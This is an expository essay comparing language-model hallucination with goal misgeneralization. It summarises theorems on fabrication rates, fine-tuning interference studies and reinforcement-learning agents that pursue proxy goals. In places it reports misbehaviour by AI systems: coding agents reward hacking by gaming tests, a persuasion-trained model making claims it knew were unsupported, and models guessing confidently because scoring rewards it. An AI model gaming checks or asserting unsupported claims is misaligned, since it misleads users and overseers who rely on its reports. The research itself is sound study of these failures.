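# Are Hallucination and Goal Misgeneralization the Same Phenomenon?

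## What the two failures are and what "the same phenomenon" could mean

A language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT and Claude, hallucinates when it produces plausible but false statements. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning system competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation, even though its training rewarded the right behaviour. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, treating hallucination as a problem of factual reliability and goal misgeneralization as a problem for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Yet both seem to happen because the system met something its training had not settled and carried on confidently anyway. How far that makes them the same phenomenon depends on what training left unsettled in each case and on what "the same phenomenon" means.

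### An invented birthday

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

Here, *fabrication* means a plausible but false statement presented as fact. Most papers call this "hallucination", a word whose meaning has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts that researchers first applied the word to machine translations unrelated to the source sentence, and then to summaries containing material the document did not support, even if that material was true. The birthday example fits a later usage, in which researchers check statements against the world rather than a source text.

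The way language models are trained helps explain where such a date comes from. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. *Pretraining* adjusts a language model's weights step by step so that it gives higher probability to the word that comes next in a huge body of text. *Post-training* adjusts the same weights further, using example answers and scores that people or other programs give to the model's output. Pretraining doesn't label text as true or false, so a birthday in the right format can get a high probability even if it is someone else's.

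Two more terms describe how a system handles its uncertainty. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probability and actual frequency. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. *Abstention* is declining to answer or act, such as by saying "I don't know" or asking for help. Calibration alone does not tell a system when to abstain. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) describe a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. They call the missing ability *discrimination* and would reserve "hallucination" for errors delivered without suitable qualification.

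### A coin in the wrong place

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The agent earned a reward for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they put the coin somewhere else after training, the agent generally ran past it to the end, still jumping gaps and dodging enemies.

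Moving the coin is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. "Go right" is a *proxy goal*, one that earned the same reward as "get the coin" throughout training but not after the coin moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case in terms of functions. Two settings of a network's weights can do equally well on the training data and behave differently elsewhere, and which of them training produces depends on the network's built-in leanings and on chance. This is *underdetermination*, where several answers or goals fit the data and the data don't determine which one the system learns.

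Some failures under distribution shift are plain incompetence in a new situation rather than pursuit of a wrong goal. These are called *capability misgeneralization*. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent in a 3D world that gets stuck near the top of the map when they flip its view upside down. Langosco and colleagues formalised the distinction using two probabilities for a recorded run of behaviour, τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of τ if it came from something pursuing a reward, averaged over possible rewards. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability of τ if it came from a fixed rule with no aim, averaged over possible rules. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the intended reward is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world where they could compute both, a run that went reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability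 of being goal-directed, while a run that got stuck had a probability of about 0.07.

Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a prompt or a little further training would quickly get it to do the task. Otherwise, they count the failure as one of capability. They use "goal" to mean only a task that the behaviour can be viewed as performing well, which does not imply that the system desires anything or that its network represents a goal.

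### Two meanings of "beyond the training data"

Training data can be treated as a sample from some source. The *training support* is the range of inputs that source could have supplied. An obscure person's birthday lies inside the support, because text about birthdays is ordinary and a slightly larger or different collection of web pages might have included this one. But the birthday is either absent from the sample or present once and poorly learned.

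Kalai and colleagues analyse fabrication without distribution shift. In their proofs, the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, and errors still arise. In the supplement to their later journal article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they use the *missing mass*, the probability that a new example from the same source was not in the training sample.

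The program that generated CoinRun's training levels always put the coin at the right-hand end. However many more levels it generated, none would have a coin in the middle, so the coin and the right-hand end would still coincide. More text of the same kind, by contrast, would eventually include the birthday.

The two failures also differ in what information is missing. In the birthday case it is a fact about the world that can't be inferred from patterns in the remaining text, while in the coin case it is a fact about what the designers wanted. Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives a household example of the second kind. A robot learns to make coffee on a counter that never holds anything but mugs and ingredients, and one day there is a vase on it. The robot's training is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

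The contrast is less clean in general than in these examples. Shah and colleagues trained one agent in a grid world on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting. In longer episodes the monsters were often gone, and the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, the only thing that earned it reward. Monster-free moments were rare in training but possible. Some false answers, meanwhile, come from distribution shift. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, an unusual variant that may lead a model to answer wrongly. They list distribution shift as one factor alongside computationally hard questions and errors copied from the training text. Other errors are not beyond the training data in either sense. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK",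 which Kalai and colleagues attribute mostly to a poor model, since a related model that reasons step by step got it right.

For commercial language models the support is mostly guesswork, because, as Plaut notes, companies do not publish the training data of most of them.

### How strong a claim is "the same"?

The weakest version is a *shared description*, in which one sentence covers both failures. Definitions and examples are enough to support it, provided the sentence also excludes some other failures. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) offers a version of such a sentence when it links hallucination to a model failing to detect unfamiliar inputs and answering them overconfidently. But that would also fit the pneumonia detectors Plaut mentions, which learned from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on those from other hospitals. A description that covers most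 machine learning failures is too broad to be informative about these two, even if it is true of both.

A *shared cause* is a feature of training that produces both failures, such as a gap in the data or a scoring rule that never rewards abstention. Testing for one requires an intervention. Suppose a developer began to reward "I don't know", and the system then invented fewer dates and also asked for clarification when its task became ambiguous. That would be good evidence of a shared cause, if the system's general skill had stayed the same. Improvement on both in newer models would be much weaker evidence, since newer models do better on most things.

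*Shared machinery* means that the same components inside the network produce both failures. Testing for it requires tools from interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity, and a *feature* is a pattern of that activity that represents a recognizable concept. A probe that detected both invented dates and agents pursuing the wrong goal would be some evidence of shared machinery, but it might be detecting something that merely accompanies both, such as an unfamiliar input. *Steering*, which changes the activity while the network runs, is a stricter test. If the machinery is shared, altering one component should affect both failures without affecting unrelated behaviour.

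Neither of the stronger claims implies the other. The same gap in training could cause both failures through separate parts of a network, and a single component that detects unfamiliar inputs could go unused for a different reason in each case.

### Positions in the literature

Plaut comes closest to grouping the two failures together. He lists both hallucination and rogue AI as harms and argues that, at least in some cases, they result from distribution shift. He reasons that a system hopefully behaved well in training, since otherwise it should not have been deployed, so if it behaves badly in use, something has probably changed. He applies this to alignment by defining alignment in terms of behaviour and asking whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) takes a similar view and stresses that models can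 misgeneralize without any deception. Its examples include *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after further training on narrow bad examples.

Plaut calls the framework a useful lens but not the only one, and he distinguishes "trying to be safe and failing" from not trying. He also excludes any fault that was already present in training, even if testers missed it because it was rare. So if Kalai and colleagues are right that models fabricate on questions from the training distribution itself, a large share of fabrication is not misgeneralization by Plaut's rule.

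Bowen Xu's *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) goes further and reduces hallucination to a generalization problem. In a "closed world", where training and test distributions agree, more data and better methods can make errors rare. In an "open world" of unbounded time, space and tasks, no finite amount of experience guarantees that the next answer will be correct. Xu sets aside errors from outdated facts, such as naming a former capital, and sorts the rest into false memorization, where the model contradicts something in its training data, and false generalization, where it extends the data in the wrong direction. Xu thinks false memorization can in principle be corrected but false generalization cannot be eliminated. Xu also argues that abstaining doesn't fully solve the problem, because a system that has learned "1+1=2" and "x\*2=x+x" should not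 answer "I don't know" to 1\*2.

This argument could apply to goals as well as facts. An agent that runs to the wall has also picked one of several plausible extensions of its experience, though Xu applies the idea only to language models and people. The invented birthday fits less well, because Xu describes false generalization as missing an answer that was absent from training but that a human could infer, and nobody can infer a stranger's birthday. Xu also disagrees with Kalai and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Kalai and colleagues point out that a machine would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed table and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else, and Xu would reply that nobody wants such a machine.

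The boldest claim of identity is about a related pair of failures. *Epistemic Traps* (Xingcheng Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that hallucination is formally the same as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. In its model, a learner chooses between a fluent falsehood, which a scoring program approves with probability p_F, and a truthful answer, which it approves with probability p_T. The learner is built on the false assumption that the two probabilities add up to one. Suppose p_T is 0.8 and p_F is 0.6. A learner that starts by fabricating is approved 60% of the time, so it estimates that truthful answers would be approved only 40% of the time and keeps fabricating, although the true figure is 80%. For this learner, truth is the only stable outcome when p_T > 0.5 > p_F, whereas a learner without the false assumption needs only p_T > p_F.

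The equations do not change if "agreement" replaces "falsehood". The argument is relevant to goal misgeneralization because fluency serves as a proxy for accuracy, much as the right-hand wall did for the coin. The argument provides only a shared description, though an exact one. The derivation assumes the learner's flaw, and the accompanying behavioural experiments cannot show that the flaw exists inside a network.

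*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on coding agents, argues for distinguishing fabrication from reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring rule. An agent is reward hacking if its program passes the tests by regenerating values it should have stored, since the tests reward that shortcut. If the program instead calls a compression library that doesn't exist, the agent has fabricated the library without being rewarded for it.

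### Capability or goal?

Langosco and colleagues could separate capabilities from goals because, in reinforcement learning, these correspond roughly to how the environment works and what the reward is. They warn that the two are hard to disentangle in supervised learning, where a system learns from examples of correct output. Next-word prediction is close to supervised learning, so it is not obvious whether fabrication is a failure of capabilities or of goals.

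Yona and colleagues treat fabrication as a capability failure. They conjecture that models cannot tell their errors from their knowledge well enough to withhold only the errors. On a common measure of this ability, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, published results for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation at 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. On this account, most fabrication is closer to the capability failure of the agent stuck at the top of the map than to the goal misgeneralization of the agent that runs past the coin.

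Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* takes the opposite view. It compares a model that fabricates to a student who fills in every blank on an exam. According to the essay, the model guesses because training rewarded lucky guesses and did not punish unlucky ones, which makes this "a story about alignment". That explanation doesn't quite fit pretraining, which does penalize confident wrong predictions. It better fits later training stages that reward correct answers and give no credit for "I don't know".

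Shah and colleagues' capability condition helps here because applying it requires stating the intended goal. If the goal was to state Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 probably couldn't do it, and the failure was one of capability. If the goal was to give the date when known and otherwise abstain, as instructed in the prompt, inability is a weaker explanation. Three attempts produced three different dates, and Yona and colleagues call this kind of inconsistency uncertainty. They hold that a model can in principle report its uncertainty, even though it cannot always detect its own errors.

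Even then, the invented date is goal misgeneralization only if training rewarded the right behaviour. If the scoring favoured guessing over abstaining, the model did what it was rewarded for, and the fault lies in the scoring. Shah and colleagues had the same difficulty with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. They could not tell whether this was goal misgeneralization, because the people rating its answers may have preferred the harmful ones.

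Fabrication may also be too mixed a category to place on one side. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates confabulation, which persists when the prompt is reworded or the sampling settings change, from "semantic illusion", in which a model gets a question wrong although it can answer an equivalent one correctly. People make a similar mistake when they say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the ark. Lack of knowledge cannot explain a semantic illusion, because the model has the knowledge it needs.

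*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tries to sort fabrications by cause. The researchers trained a model to persuade, collected claims it had made up, and asked it to judge each one, both outside the conversation and back in its persuading role. They classed a claim as deception if the model could recognize it as unsupported but had made it anyway, and as hallucination if the model failed to recognize it as unsupported. The model got worse at recognizing unsupported claims as persuasion training went on, so a fabrication that looks like a lack of capability late in training may be one the model could have caught earlier.

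## How training produces fabricated facts

A language model can fabricate facts even if every sentence in its training text was true. Kalai and colleagues proved this by relating a model's error rate when writing statements to its error rate when judging whether a given statement is valid. Statements are easier to judge when they follow patterns, as spelling does, and they point out that large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave a parenthesis open. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that never came across a particular person's birthday cannot judge whether a date is right and will often write a wrong one.

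### From writing to judging

The proof considers a finite set of plausible texts, excluding gibberish. Each text belongs either to V, the set of valid texts, or to E, the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets. The training text comes from a distribution p that gives errors zero probability. The pretrained model has a distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

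In the judging task, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid", half the texts come from p and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The language model needs no extra training to act as the judge. It accepts a text if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The share of texts it misjudges is err_iiv. The theorem is then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that p̂ gives to the texts the model would accept and the total probability that p gives to those same texts.

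The factor of two comes from the judge's two kinds of mistake. If the judge accepts an error, the model writes that error with probability above 1/|E|, but it appears in the judging task with probability only 1/(2|E|). Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Showing that rejected valid texts also lead to errors takes one more step. Suppose the judge rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the judging task. If δ is zero, the model must also put 30% of its probability on texts below the threshold. At most |V| of these texts are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts can't take up much of that 30%, and the rest goes to errors.

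For a single unseen birthday, the bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It misjudges all the valid texts and none of the errors, which makes err_iiv one half. No date has a probability above the threshold, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

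### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The theorem would matter little if ordinary training left δ large. Pretraining minimizes the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −log p̂(x) over training texts x, which is high when the model gives a low probability to text that occurs. Suppose the accepted texts make up 70% of the training distribution but the model gives them only 60% of its probability. Multiplying the model's probabilities for these texts by a number s slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ at s = 1. So whenever δ is not zero, a simple adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, and training a sufficiently flexible network should find it.

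A δ of zero is easy to achieve. A model that had learned nothing about language could do it by giving every text the same probability. In published tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 before reinforcement learning was much better calibrated than a δ of zero requires, though post-training can weaken calibration.

A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 correctly represents the uncertainty. The falsehood appears only when the program picks one date and prints it as a plain statement. The program could print the probability instead, but Kalai and colleagues use being 1/365 certain of 7 March as an example of how unnatural explicit probabilities can sound.

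A model can avoid fabricating by abstaining, and the theorem allows for this through δ. Suppose the training text answers a birthday question half the time and says "I don't know" the other half. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, since abstaining counts as valid. But it gives abstention a probability of 1 where the training text gives it one half, so δ is one half and the theorem no longer guarantees any errors. This is why Kalai and colleagues hold that fabrication is inevitable only for *base models*, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. Adding more "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough, because a calibrated model would abstain only as often as the text does and guess the rest of the time.

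### Counting the facts that appear once

Nobody can measure err_iiv for everything a model might write, but for arbitrary facts like birthdays, the *singleton rate* can stand in for it. This is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. If a collection holds 1,000 statements of people's birthdays and 200 of them are about someone who appears only once, the singleton rate is 20%.

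The count estimates how much the collection is missing. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after Alan Turing, who had the idea, and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. If you remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, the chance that none of the other 999 concerns the same person is exactly 200 in 1,000. The removed statement is much like a new one from the same source, so about 20% of new statements should concern someone not yet in the collection.

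For those people, a calibrated base model can only guess, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in pretraining, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Country capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

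In the theory, the 20% error rate comes from people the model never saw in training, so a model could perfectly memorize every fact it saw only once and still have this error rate. The percentage also assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training data. The error rate would be lower on a quiz about celebrities and higher on one about people known only from their obituaries.

The exact version, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts three terms from the singleton rate sr:

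err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question (the smallest number, if questions differ) and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, the first correction is about half a percentage point. The second accounts for bad luck in sampling and shrinks slowly as N grows. If δ is zero and the singleton rate is 20%, the guaranteed error rate is at least about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with a hundred million. So "at least 20%" is a fair approximation for web-sized collections but not for small ones.

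The result covers any learning method, including ones that don't predict the next word. A program's output cannot depend on answers missing from its training data, so the proof can treat the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. The minimum error rate could not be proved much higher, because an earlier paper that this work builds on had already described a program that comes close to it. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) showed that a program that memorizes its training data and guesses at random about the rest is calibrated and errs at close to the singleton rate. That version had no prompts and no option to abstain.

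None of this requires distribution shift, though Kalai and colleagues expect it to add further errors. Explaining both fabrication and goal misgeneralization as behaviour under distribution shift would therefore leave out the kind of fabrication that theorists understand best.

### Is calibration to blame?

The proof relies on calibration, but Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent fabrication. They define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's original setting, a model must innovate to fabricate, and a model that innovates will almost certainly fabricate, whether or not it is calibrated. A model that always abstains avoids fabrication because it says nothing new, and its poor calibration is a side effect.

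Das and Srivastava's bound does not depend on the size of the training collection, so more data alone cannot bring fabrication to zero in a model that still innovates. Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound, under its basic assumptions, became weaker as the collection grew, which left open the possibility that enough text would end fabrication.

The argument depends mainly on two assumptions, that true statements are rare among plausible ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The second assumption suits birthdays but not questions like Bowen Xu's 1\*2, where a model can have good reason to say something new. The setting also defines truth only by the source of the training text, so a true statement that this source would never contain counts as a hallucination.

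Innovation in this sense is close to extrapolation beyond the training data in the popular explanation. But the theorem applies where there is no pattern to extrapolate from, and it does not predict whether a model will extend a real pattern correctly.

### How well the count predicts

Miao and Kearns tested the predicted relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They fine-tuned language models on invented biographies, varying how often each one appeared, and measured the share of generated statements that were false. The training sets ranged from ones where most biographies appeared several times to ones where nearly every biography appeared once. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the results largely corroborate the link between fabrication, the singleton rate and calibration. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery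 Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) also treats them as evidence that more novelty in the training set drives more fabrication.

Invented biographies are a favourable test for the theory because they contain the kind of arbitrary fact it describes. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may recall facts well when asked directly and still fabricate heavily when writing freely, or the reverse.

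The singleton rate does not explain invented references well. Publications tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references have been among the best-known fabrications. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, all three gave a wrong title and a wrong year. These errors do not contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum rate of fabrication. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how networks store such facts, since networks record titles less reliably than a database would.

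A second source of error is a model's inability to use information that its training data contain. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" illustrates this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

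### Why later training keeps the guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several post-training methods do reduce fabrication. They argue that it persists because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model assigns its best guess a 1% chance of being right, guessing has an expected score of 0.01 points and abstaining scores zero. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, abstaining never has the best expected score under this grading.

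"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, a broken fix and an admission of uncertainty both score zero. The exception is WildBench, where another language model grades replies to real user requests out of ten. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations, so a reply with made-up facts may still score higher than one that admits uncertainty.

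Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. As *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports, o4-mini answered almost everything while GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
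| o4-mini, told that only right answers earn credit | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only right answers earn credit | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini has higher accuracy despite making more than three times as many errors. Adding one instruction then made GPT-5-mini guess more often. Its rate of correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its error rate by about 56, so it would have been wrong on most of the questions it had previously declined to answer. At least for this model, the rate of fabrication depends heavily on the scoring information in the prompt, as well as on the model's knowledge.

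The same article shows how accuracy scores can discourage a developer from fixing the problem. The researchers had each of four leading models answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers differed. With Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but right answers fell from 71% to 61%. Accuracy dropped for the other three models too. A developer who compared versions by accuracy would have rejected the change for all four models. Under scoring rules that penalize wrong answers, the developer would have accepted it.

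This is good evidence about incentives but weaker evidence about causes, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules and compare how much they fabricated. They propose that scoring rules affect models indirectly, through developers choosing the data, designs and training methods that raise headline scores. That seems plausible, but it leaves open how much of a given model's guessing comes from those choices and how much remains from pretraining.

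### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

In *supervised fine-tuning*, a stage of post-training, the model learns from example answers, which sometimes contain facts it did not pick up in pretraining. Researchers suspected that training on such answers teaches the model to assert things it has no basis for.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of facts the models already knew and facts they didn't, then tested them on other facts they had known before fine-tuning. The models learned the new facts slowly, and as they learned them, they got more of the test questions wrong.

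*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang and colleagues, 2024) examined how models respond to questions they cannot answer. According to a summary of this line of work in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned model responds to an unknown question by imitating the answers it saw for unknown examples in fine-tuning. If those answers were confident and specific, its answer will be too. By the same logic, if they were "I don't know", the model should abstain.

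Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the earlier experiment and disputed the idea that the damage comes from a learned habit of guessing. They fine-tuned a model on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it never got right, and tested it on other known facts kept out of fine-tuning. In a small version of the open model Qwen 2.5, accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93% after one or two passes through the data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. A larger Qwen model and a Llama model showed the same pattern.

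They then compared three explanations. The model might have learned to answer whether or not it knows, it might have run out of room for facts, or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. To tell these apart, they taught the model the countries of made-up places. Some had city-like names such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million city-like names, accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points, while with random labels it never dropped by more than 4.

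City-like names did more harm than random ones, which we wouldn't expect if fine-tuning on unknown facts simply taught the model to guess, or if the model had run out of capacity. Kaplan and colleagues also tested names that were partly city-like and partly random. With 10,000 new facts, the loss rose from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the made-up names came closer to real cities in the model's internal activity. They measured that closeness before fine-tuning, so it predicted the loss.

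Their mathematical account treats the network as a memory that links an internal pattern for each name, k, to an answer. When the model learns a new fact, its score for answer y to a question about an old name changes by roughly

η · ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the size of the training step. The first bracket measures how far the new answer pushes the score for y, where u_y and u_new are the directions in the network's output for the two answers and ū is the average direction over all answers, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The second bracket is the overlap between the two names. Training the model to answer that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar patterns. With a random label, the first bracket is just as large, but the overlap with other names is almost zero. Kaplan and colleagues present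 the account as qualitative, meaning that it can predict which conditions cause more forgetting but not exactly how much.

A further experiment supports the interference explanation. Penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities during fine-tuning, a method called self-distillation, reduced the loss on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. Penalizing changes to the weights had no such benefit. Dang and colleagues found that adding a small number of known facts late in training was also a partial remedy. They also cite a 2025 finding that after a model learns new facts, the answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which fits with interference spreading beyond the questions trained on.

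The two sides measured different things, so they disagree less than they appear to. Kaplan and colleagues count a hallucination only when the model gets wrong a question it used to get right, and they distinguish this from fabrication caused by gaps in pretraining. The imitation finding concerns questions the model could never answer. Fine-tuning on random labels might make a model more likely to invent an answer about a stranger while leaving its knowledge of Milan intact, and Kaplan and colleagues' measure would not detect that change.

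The two mechanisms also differ in how closely they resemble goal misgeneralization. A model that learned "always give an answer" from examples in which answering was always right has learned something like a proxy goal, because the examples whose answers it knew fit "answer when you know" equally well. A model that starts placing Milan in Greece because of a similar name has lost a fact it once had, which is a failure of capability.

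## How training produces wrong goals

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if every reward it receives is correct. Alignment researchers had discussed this possibility online since at least 2016, often by analogy with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations, using modified games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates so many different levels that an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route.

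### Four experiments in simple games

In CoinRun, the only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, and there were no penalties. The agent trained on 100,000 levels, and according to Plaut, an agent trained this way collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training. When the coin is somewhere else, an agent running to the right will still sometimes hit it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agent missed visible coins less often, so the coin still had some influence on it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, the agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

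The second game was a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

In another version of the maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way. This counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in the training levels favoured either goal.

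The last game had keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while keys earned nothing by themselves. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Collecting keys was a means to the reward, rather than a perfect stand-in for it as going right had been in CoinRun, and the agent kept collecting them when more keys no longer helped.

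### More varied levels

Langosco and colleagues then trained several CoinRun agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the training levels. Placing it at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position less, keeping it within the last fifth of the level, and their agent still learned to collect coins anywhere.

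The wrong goal was harder to remove in the maze experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region in the upper right, and made the region larger for each new agent. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese. A proxy goal can therefore persist through training even if it doesn't match the reward perfectly.

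Making 2% of the training levels unusual can fix the agent's goal in CoinRun because one rule, "get the coin", covers every level. An agent that learns the rule from those few levels can apply it to levels it has never seen. A few extra examples can't fix invented birthdays this way, because no rule lets a model work out one person's birthday from other people's.

Adding variety also requires designers to guess which features of training might matter. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. It might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever she prefers, and its designers would have had little reason to include a pandemic in the training data. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features of the world always stay the same throughout training,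 such as the absence of a major world war.

### What decides between two goals that fit

Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations, since otherwise it would just fail in them. There must also be a proxy goal that the agent could learn instead of the intended one. Both conditions are easy to meet, but they don't guarantee goal misgeneralization, because the agent might still learn the intended goal.

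Shah and colleagues show how such a tie arises with a flight-booking assistant that contains no neural network. The assistant scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. It then searches for weights that reproduce the past choices of its user, Alice. Her true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. In both training examples, she chose the only non-stop flight, which happened to be a night flight. The weights 1, −5 and 2 reproduce these choices just as well, but they describe someone who likes expensive night flights. With those weights, the assistant then books the flight Alice would like least.

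More examples of the same kind would not help, because both sets of weights would also score perfectly on them. Which set training produces depends on the learner. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to favour proxies that are easier to learn, either because they use simpler features or because they give more frequent feedback. For instance, keys turn up more often than chests that the agent can open.

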